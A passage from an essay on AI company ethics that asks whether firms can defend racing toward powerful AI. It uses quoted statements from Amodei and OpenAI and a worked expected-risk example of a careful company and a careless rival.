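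The companies and some of their critics also disagree about whether the gamble is avoidable. Amodei (2026) calls the passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, while Karpf writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI, which means that people ought to continue, not that they are unable to stop. If stopping is possible, a company has to defend its decision to continue, and it can't tell the victims that there was no alternative.

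In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So he seems to think the company could stop, even if the rest of the world wouldn't.

The companies clearly have some control over the timing. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, though no incident had forced it to. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on the same day, Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes,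 with safeguards before each step up. Either company would find it hard to tell the victims of a later launch that it had no choice about when to go ahead.

A company could still argue that its own restraint would make things worse. Suppose a careless rival would launch a system with a 3% risk of killing everyone, and a more careful company can prevent this by first launching a system with a 1% risk. The careful company would reduce expected deaths from 240 million to 80 million. If this were true, it would be a much better answer to the victims than saying that everyone had the same chance, because the company would have lowered each person's risk.

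But the company would need good evidence that its rival was going to launch anyway, that its own system was safer, and that its launch stopped the rival's. If both companies launched and the risks were independent, the chance of extinction would rise to 1 − 0.99 × 0.97, or about 4%, so the careful company would have added to the danger. Häggström thinks that "if we don't do it, then someone else will" may explain why companies race, but he warns that an explanation isn't automatically an excuse. If every company gives this reason, each may be right that the others wouldn't stop, but together they would be imposing a risk they could have avoided by agreeing to wait.
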